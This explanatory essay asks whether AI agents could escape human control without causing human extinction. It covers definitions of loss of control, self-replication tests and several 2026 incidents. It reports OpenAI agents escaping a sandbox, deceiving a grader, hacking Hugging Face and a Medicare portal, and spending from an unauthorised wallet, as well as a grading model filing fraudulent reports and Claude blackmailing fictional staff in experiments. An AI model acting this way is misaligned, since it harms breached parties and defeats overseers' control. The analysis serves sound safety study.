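# Whether autonomous AI agents could escape human control without causing human extinction

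## From autonomous action to extinction: the steps and the terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, software or machines, with little human direction at each step. Agents sometimes act against the wishes of the people who run them. Researchers in AI safety have argued for years about whether AI systems could permanently escape human control and whether any humans would survive if they did. People often treat these two questions as one.

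The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

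Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, backed Coxon the same night (alignment is the work of getting an AI's aims to match what its developers intend). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote in a post reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The estimate is for such future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) noted that Hubinger thinks the risk from current systems is low.

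Several critics agreed that AI is dangerous but rejected the claim that it will cause human extinction. The clearest example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) says that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would not explain how humanity would be wiped out. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that less than a month later he warned on television that AI would cost lives and called for regulation. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan also rejects the "doomers'" view but sees real risks elsewhere. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is harsher, calling the destruction of humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Forlini mainly objected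 that Coxon had not named a specific project to shut down or law to pass.

### Five steps

Hubinger and Marcus can agree that a misbehaving agent is a problem. Listing every step that would have to happen between that agent's misbehavior and human extinction helps show where they disagree.

1. An agent acts against its instructions.
2. People try to stop it and cannot.
3. The agent, or AI systems that come after it, gain power over the world.
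4. Humanity loses the ability to shape its own future.
5. Every human being dies.

Each step requires premises that the previous one does not establish. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests without changing them, and the agent deletes the failing test. The agent has disobeyed its instructions, but the episode ends when the person notices and restores the file. In a larger case in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini points out that the law would treat such conduct as a crime if a person were involved.

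For people to be unable to stop an agent, something more has to be true, such as nobody noticing in time or the agent running somewhere its operators cannot reach. An office might set an agent to reorder supplies, see it order far too much and close the session, but the deliveries would keep coming if the agent had scheduled the job on a machine whose password only a former employee knew. Legal and policy definitions of loss of control differ on whether a lapse counts if people can eventually correct it, as this office surely could. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of its day could not leave a whole society unable to stop them. The Axios piece says AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, concealing what it does, evading the people who monitor it, getting into systems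 that run things in the real world, and keeping itself from being switched off.

An AI agent that nobody can stop may still have no reason to take over the world, or no means of doing so. Taking over would require very ambitious goals or many systems working toward the same end, as well as defeating people and any AI they still controlled. Extinction would require still more, since even a catastrophe that killed 99 in every 100 people would leave about 80 million alive.

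The chances along the chain multiply:

P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that people cannot stop some AI system, given that AI systems act against instructions, and the later terms follow the same pattern. Agents already act against instructions, so P(1) is close to 1 and four conditional probabilities remain. If each is 80%, the probability of extinction by this route is about 41%. If each is 50%, it is about 6%. If the four are equal, each has to be about 56% for the total to reach 10%. Anyone who gives extinction by this route a 10% chance must give AI power over the world at least a 10% chance, but a 10% chance of AI power over the world is consistent with any chance of extinction by this route up to 10%.

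Other paths could lead to the same outcome, and Hubinger's figure may include some of them. People could use an obedient AI to design a biological weapon, one of the dangers that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes under doom. Humanity could also gradually lose control of its future as machines replace people in the economy and in government, without any AI system seizing control.

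### Autonomy risks

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear if one appeared.

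Autonomy risks, which come first on the list, are risks that AI systems act on goals or plans that their developers and users did not intend. The adviser has to ask what the country itself wants, whether it is hostile, and whether it could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. The other worries do not require the AI to have unwelcome plans of its own. They are terrorists who use the country's abilities, a dictator or company that owns it, the economic shock of its peaceful work, and the upheaval that would follow from so much new technology.

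Defined like that, the term covers everything from deleting a test file to exterminating humanity, and Amodei's examples range that widely. In laboratory experiments, Claude, Anthropic's model, blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. At the other extreme, Amodei describes an AI that concludes it is playing a video game whose goal is to exterminate every other player. He thinks a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so the main uncertainty is whether it would try. He holds that misalignment (when an AI has aims that go against what its developers intended) is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but is a real risk. In the essay's summary of the pessimists' case, AI systems seize control of the world and then, probably as a side effect, "disempower or destroy humanity", two outcomes that require quite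 different premises.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei writes "autonomy" where "AI takeover" or "everyone dies" would be blunter, and that this gives readers who would rather not listen an easy excuse not to. The complaint seems fair about tone, but "everyone dies" would be a worse name for the category, since most of what belongs in it kills nobody. Mowshowitz also disagrees on substance, arguing that it may hardly matter whether AI systems choose to take over, because systems that merely took part in the economy would soon control a growing share of its resources and so in effect take over without trying.

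### Power over people and power to do things

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI systems seek and acquire great power, and asks what follows for everyone else. He thinks it is too quick to conclude that people would then have less power, though this may seem obvious.

The answer depends on what "power" means. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, while power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. If one party has illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other has by definition lost something. Legitimate power over people need not disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the players with their consent and for their benefit. One party can also gain power to do things without others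 losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and become able to do far more, and the patients can do more as well.

AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. This argument is about power as the ability to do things, but the claim that one side's gain must be another's loss holds for power as domination. Bales shows that the two claims together do not imply that humans lose out, because they use "power" in different senses.

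The argument can still be repaired, but only with extra premises. AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. They might also take resources that people need. The severity of the harm depends heavily on the systems' goals. Bales compares a trading system that aims to advise on one stock within the next minute with one that aims to make ever more money, with no limit on time or method. The first has little reason to run civilisation, while the second might treat even slight human interference as a threat.

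Capability also affects whether an AI system would dominate people. A weak system cannot control them, and a sufficiently strong one has less reason to, because it gains little from their work and has little to fear from their anger. Domination for the sake of labour or safety therefore belongs to a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, and it might last only as long as AI systems remain in that range. Bales adds that very strong systems might still remake the world in dangerous ways, and that if people have nothing to offer, such systems have one less reason not to harm them. Still, Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

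Besides domination, Bales distinguishes two losses that are often grouped together as "disempowerment". In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, including getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the future of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still keep their homes, food and friends. Disempowerment as a step towards extinction means disenfranchisement, which can happen without anyone dying.

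Disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely. Bales notes that people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. But extinction would still require something to kill people, either on purpose or as a by-product of some other project.

### Existential catastrophe and "doom"

Philosophers who write about these risks often use a broader concept than extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bales quotes, includes among existential risks both extinction and other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

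Neither definition requires anyone to die. A billion people might live comfortably on land that AI systems set aside for them, with no prospect of ever deciding anything larger than what to plant. If that condition were permanent and closed off most of what humanity might have become, it would be an existential catastrophe. A plague that killed four billion people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. Because the definitions depend on what is permanently lost, they do not correspond exactly to the steps in the chain. Humanity could lose power for fifty years and regain it, which would be disempowerment but would not meet either definition. Bales also leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, in which case they would not be catastrophes at all.

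Public debate usually calls all of this "doom". Researchers quote their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. Axios notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 25% one after the other, although Hinton's figure is for extinction and Amodei's is for the chance that things go "really, really badly".

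Two forecasters can both put the risk from AI at 20% and still differ tenfold on the probability of extinction. One may mean extinction, while the other means an AI takeover and thinks people would survive nine takeovers in ten, which puts extinction at 2%. Conversely, two people who agree about every step of the chain can report very different numbers because they are giving the probabilities of different steps.

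The September exchange blurs extinction with other outcomes throughout. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, without specifying what would be similarly bad. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes those words, although loss of control is not extinction. Elsewhere Christiano distinguished the two. He expects that without more robust alignment, people will permanently lose control of superintelligence, and then "most people could die", as quoted by Axios. That wording allows for survivors, and even for nobody dying.

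## How losses of control are defined and graded

"Loss of control", the phrase Christiano used, also appears in laws, bills and official reports, where its meaning varies. In 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data that a service runs on, although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. This would count as a loss of control under some of these texts but not others.

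### One deleted database, four definitions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies that offer the most advanced models in the European Union a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. The Code's definition of loss of control covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this covers the database incident, because the agent did the opposite of what a person had clearly ordered. The definition does not depend on whether the person can regain control afterwards.

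Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, doubt that the drafters meant this. They point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) that the Code lists loss of control among its "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The loss of one database would hardly meet those conditions. They are probably right about the drafters' intention, but a company has to work it out by reading two parts of the Code together.

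The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by an expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used a stricter definition. It required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The deleted database does not count, however bad the damage, because people could stop the agent straight away.

Two American texts from 29 September 2025 define loss of control very differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include acting against instructions, breaking operators' rules, going beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the last item on the list mentions harm. The database agent's behaviour fits at least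 two of the seven, but the definition also covers a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English.

The bill would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would collect data on how likely these and other incidents are. Because the bill would not punish companies for such lapses, its wide definition does less damage than it would in a law that fined them for each one. But a count of loss-of-control scenarios under this definition would give Congress very little information about how close anyone had come to a disaster.

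On the day the senators introduced their bill, California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists loss of control of such a model among these incidents if it causes death or bodily injury. The deleted database would therefore count only if the deletion hurt somebody, perhaps because it held a hospital's records of drug allergies.

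Under that heading, it makes no difference whether people regain control. It covers an agent that injures one person and is switched off a minute later, but not one that escapes permanently and injures nobody, although that escape might fall under a different heading. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists as an incident a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

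California defines loss of control by the harm it causes, while Bengio's report defines it by whether people can regain control. The Apollo researchers' own scheme grades harm and recoverability separately, at least in principle.

### The Apollo taxonomy

Stix and colleagues first looked for a definition in industries with longer experience. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Neither meaning fits a system that might itself cause the loss of control, so they turned to the AI literature to see what researchers describe when they imagine losing control.

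They reviewed 130 works, including academic papers, think-tank reports and government publications, and applied three filters. A passage first had to contain a scenario, meaning a detailed account of the events that led to an outcome or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. The scenario then had to fit the definition of loss of control in at least one of four documents: the Code, the first Safety Report, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety. Forty scenarios passed these two filters. Finally, the outcome had to be specific enough to estimate its cost in dollars, which left 12 scenarios. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. All 12 come from eight works, two of which supplied three scenarios each.

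The scenarios differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a loss of control affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing more damage and to halt whatever it has already set in motion. It does not include how hard the damage is to repair. If an AI system released a virus, persistence would include the difficulty of stopping the system and the epidemic, but not the years of rebuilding afterwards.

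Stix and colleagues derive three degrees from these axes. A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database is a deviation, which they would rather not call loss of control at all. **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the four that end in extinction are strict.

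To put the scenarios on a graph, the researchers turned each estimated cost into a score:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The score is calculated from log10 of the cost in dollars, the power to which 10 must be raised to produce that number. This is divided by 14.740, the logarithm of 550 trillion, and multiplied by 100, so $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. A cost of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of 9.146 and scores 62, while $624 billion has a logarithm of 11.795 and scores 80. The second cost is nearly 450 times the first but scores 18 points higher, because each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points.

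The top of the scale is close to the researchers' estimate for human extinction, $543.5 trillion. This is the average of two figures. One is the jurist Richard Posner's $600 trillion, which values a life at $50,000, and the other is the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. For half of the scenarios the researchers found an existing estimate of a similar event, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. Their estimates give these scores:

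| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Economic collapse after people shut down a network of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Security AI locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and other infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
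| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Three months of partial blackouts in the United States and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Email assistant that makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI system that steals money to bribe people | $3 billion | 64 |

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. They based it on the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies defined how large an event must be to matter nationally. The threshold was $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation.

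That threshold suits a deleted database better than a blackout. The 2011 assessment treated a hacking attack on the power grid as a national event at a tenth of the cost. Using that lower threshold, about $140 million in today's money, would move the boundary from 62 to 55. However, Stix and colleagues say they mean their boundaries as intuitions, not exact lines.

### Measuring control in dollars

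The graph's two axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to stop. The scenarios seldom include much detail about persistence, so the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph gives no more information than a ranked list.

Stix and colleagues reason that harm which is harder to stop lasts longer and so costs more, as with blackouts and recessions. This is often true, but it fails for damage that happens fast. A trading system that destroyed $1 trillion in an afternoon before the exchange turned it off that day would score 81 for persistence. An agent that kept copying itself between neglected computers, and that nobody could get rid of, would score 52 if it cost the computers' owners $1 million a year for 50 years. The method therefore rates the system that people stopped within hours as more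 persistent than the one they never stopped. Stix and colleagues include cases where severity and persistence diverge among their open questions.

A later paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), restates the degrees as though severity and persistence were independent. It rates bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, but the original describes bounded events as difficult to contain, so the "low" rating is questionable. The later paper also has no name for low severity with high persistence, such as a harmless agent that cannot be eradicated.

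Dollars are an awkward measure of severity too. At $50,000 a life, it takes 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion. An AI system that killed 20,000 people and damaged nothing else would be classed as a deviation, although the death toll would be 400 times California's threshold for a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues would surely reject that result, and they price lives this way only for extinction and the worst pandemic. But at this price, the scale also barely distinguishes extinction from a disaster that some people survive. If 8 billion people are alive, a disaster that killed 99% of them would score 99.03, and one that killed everyone would score 99.06.

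The researchers also infer that "loss of control" does not cover the small incidents that happen today, because no concrete scenario in their sample falls below $1.4 billion. But they chose works that consider the implications of future AI progress, many of them about catastrophic risks, and such works tend to describe large losses. The gap above the $1.4 billion threshold is also narrower than it appears. The main text puts the least costly scenario, a theft, at $30 billion, but the appendix puts it at $3 billion, about twice the threshold.

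Another reason the email assistant is an odd member of the list is that its makers could have changed it at any time if they had noticed the harm. It nudges people towards more guarded messages, and over the years users become more anxious and distrustful. The researchers assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, at $2,305 each in yearly medical costs. The scenario could still count as a loss of control because it needed to fit only one of the four definitions, and the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is very broad.

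The researchers did not estimate how likely any scenario is, so the fact that four of the 12 end in extinction does not mean that a third of losses of control would. They also acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which makes such scenarios more likely to pass the last filter.

### Where survivors fit

Disempowerment does worst under that filter because nobody knows what it would cost, so Stix and colleagues put it out of scope. Their reading list includes a well-known paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, but none of the 12 scenarios comes from it.

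Of the four scenarios that Stix and colleagues recorded and priced as extinction, at least two are about disempowerment more broadly. One comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument concerns "permanent disempowerment", meaning any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form. Another comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowering humans.

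Stix and colleagues also define the strict degree inconsistently. In the summary, it covers events that make humanity extinct. Elsewhere extinction is only an example, and the boundary is existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". In the earlier scenario, a billion people live on land that AI systems have set aside for them. This is not extinction, but it is not bounded either, because nobody can end it. It would be strict if the boundary is existential catastrophe. It might not fit on the dollar scale at all, because the economy could be growing under AI rule and the formula cannot score a gain. Stix and colleagues know of this gap, since they ask in their appendix how to quantify disempowerment that does not imply extinction.

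A different measure of severity would help with part of this. They mention giving each affected person a number between 0 and 1 for the damage to their health, or measuring wellbeing. Either would treat deaths more sensibly than $50,000 a life does. But the billion people on their reserved land might be healthy and content, and would still have lost all influence over civilisation. A scheme that could place them would have to record recovery, deaths and influence separately, roughly like this:

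| Case | Can people regain control? | Deaths | Humanity's influence over its future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a database | Yes, at once | None | Unchanged |
| Security AI paralyses hospitals and ports | Yes, at great cost | Probably some | Reduced for a time |
| Agent copies itself and nobody can remove it | No | None | Unchanged |
| AI systems rule permanently and people live on | No | From none to billions | Lost |
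| AI systems kill everyone | No | Everyone | Lost |

The last two cases differ only in the number of deaths. Stix and colleagues' single cost figure merges that number with everything else.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sets out a scheme for emergency planners that first sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, then separately grades severity in three classes. Gruetzemacher adds in a footnote that even when people cannot regain control, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. The possibilities range from dystopias to humanity's complete marginalisation, all locked in indefinitely.

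The severity classes are meant to match each incident with a proportionate response. Gruetzemacher sees no point in planning a response when control is permanently lost, so irrecoverable cases are not graded, even though survival is most in doubt in those cases. Gruetzemacher also observes that preparation, such as keeping physical shutdown switches for power supplies in human hands, could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible but costly. Whether a loss of control persists therefore depends partly on the society in which it happens, and the same AI system could be harder to stop in one country than in another.

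### Later definitions

Official definitions have improved since Stix and colleagues compared them, though unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) replaced "no clear path" with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This settles whether a very costly recovery counts as a loss of control, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the first edition. The new edition separately states that the scenarios vary in severity, and it lists "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" as outcomes that some experts take seriously, so it now includes outcomes in which people survive but lose power. The database agent still falls outside the definition, because the report treats present-day misbehaviour as a reliability problem.

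But the 2026 edition does not grade severity or put a figure on "extremely costly". Its discussion of loss of control also covers only the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote excludes the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer have real control, and a chapter on human autonomy covers only part of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes almost the opposite trade-off. It keeps the vaguer "no clear path to regaining control", and its section on loss of control has no scale of severity. But the causes it covers include passively ceding control, the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems, and a slow build-up of AI influence over the economy, culture and government. Combining its range of causes with the Safety Report's test of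 recovery would give a better definition than either text has.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that work on loss of control often does not explain what control is, or what people lose when they lose it. This hardly matters for a coding agent, since people mostly want a working off switch, but it matters more for a whole society. If citizens still elect a parliament, but AI systems draft every law and no member understands the drafts well enough to change them, the citizens have kept some control and lost some, and the definitions give no way to tell whether they have kept enough.

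## Loss of control over computer networks

Whether people can switch off an agent depends on whose computers run its AI model. The agent itself is an ordinary program that sends requests to the model and acts on the replies. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can stop the agent by cutting off the replies, even if the program has spread to many other computers.

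To last on the internet, a rogue agent would need chips that nobody could take away by closing an account, and money, earned or stolen, to pay for them. It would need several copies of its weights, because a single copy would be lost with the machine that held it. It would also have to make new copies at least as fast as people removed them. If defenders wiped 30% of the copies each week, every 100 survivors would have to set up 43 new ones to keep the number steady. If defenders wiped 90%, every 100 survivors would have to set up 900. The same agent might therefore outlast a few busy system administrators but be eliminated by a serious national effort.

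Stealing the weights is hard only for closed models, whose developers guard them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights online for anyone to download. Someone could deliberately let such a model run without human control, and the developer could not recall it.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested most of these requirements separately, in simulations. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran an early set of tests when it was called ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks that a self-replicating system might face. The agents completed only the easiest.

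The UK government's AI Security Institute published a much larger test in April 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping those copies running for a long time. The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when given only the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

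In those percentages, a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. This measure is too generous for a lone agent on the real internet, where a failed theft can alert the owner. It may be about right for a group of agents that share what they learn, because one agent's success can help the rest.

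By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models succeeded on more than 60% of its replication tests. The institute still thought a real attempt would probably fail, and it had seen no model try to replicate unprompted.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes at METR found no decisive barrier that would stop a capable model once it had escaped. Rogue agents might use fraud to pay for chips, and the authorities might struggle to find them if they ran in many small, hidden places. This is a theoretical argument that nobody has tested from end to end. The models in all the tests above are at least a year old, and much of the evidence about newer ones comes from unplanned incidents.

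### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, while taking a test. The trouble had started on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and offline, but by 26 May one of them had reached the open internet.

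An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and restarted its tests. By the end of 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

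In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The three, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that agents had divided up the work, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others.

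Within hours the agents could work out the hidden text for any task. But they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to deceive the grader. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the text had been obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

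The agents found working passwords on 10 July, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the 11th and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers on the 12th. Their activity then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues say this was because the agents had found little about the grader there and many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers could identify. From 13 July agents also worked their way into OpenAI's network, and on the 19th they gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity the same day, and the company began stopping the test runs. On the 20th it connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

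The damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data and some passwords, and got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and neither company reported that anyone was hurt.

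The episode is unusual evidence about persistence because OpenAI supplied most of what the agents needed. It paid for the chips, held the weights, and kept starting new agents, which joined the message board in waves on 10 and 11 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied their weights to outside computers. The project outlasted individual agents because they left notes, tools and assignments on the board, which newcomers could use to continue the work. Shutting the agents down one at a time might not have stopped the project, although ending the whole test did.

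*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the system had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward said this in July, before the investigators had published their findings on the message board, but his point about motive still seems right. Agents that cheat on a test have no evident use for world power. However, many of them took up a goal nobody had set them, which is less reassuring. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. A few refused and left.

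The agents also ran without many of the protections on OpenAI's public products. In a later test, those protections could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The Medicare breach and the other published cases

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of capable agents. At the time, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites five weeks earlier.

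Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

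Nobody stopped this agent. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and on 10 September it emailed the government's address for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the email for a day and a half. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. When the government disclosed the breach later that month, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

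The harm was slight, but the delay before OpenAI's warning matters more to whether an agent could persist than what this one took. An agent that tried to stay in the portal could have had almost 12 weeks before the warning arrived. It might have been detected sooner, since an intruder that remains active leaves more traces than one that visits for an hour.

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases belong to a longer series. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found out about them months later.

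In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and made a payment from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Forlini mentions no injuries in these cases. The wallet case is the most relevant to self-replication because it shows an agent taking money without permission, if only for a single payment.

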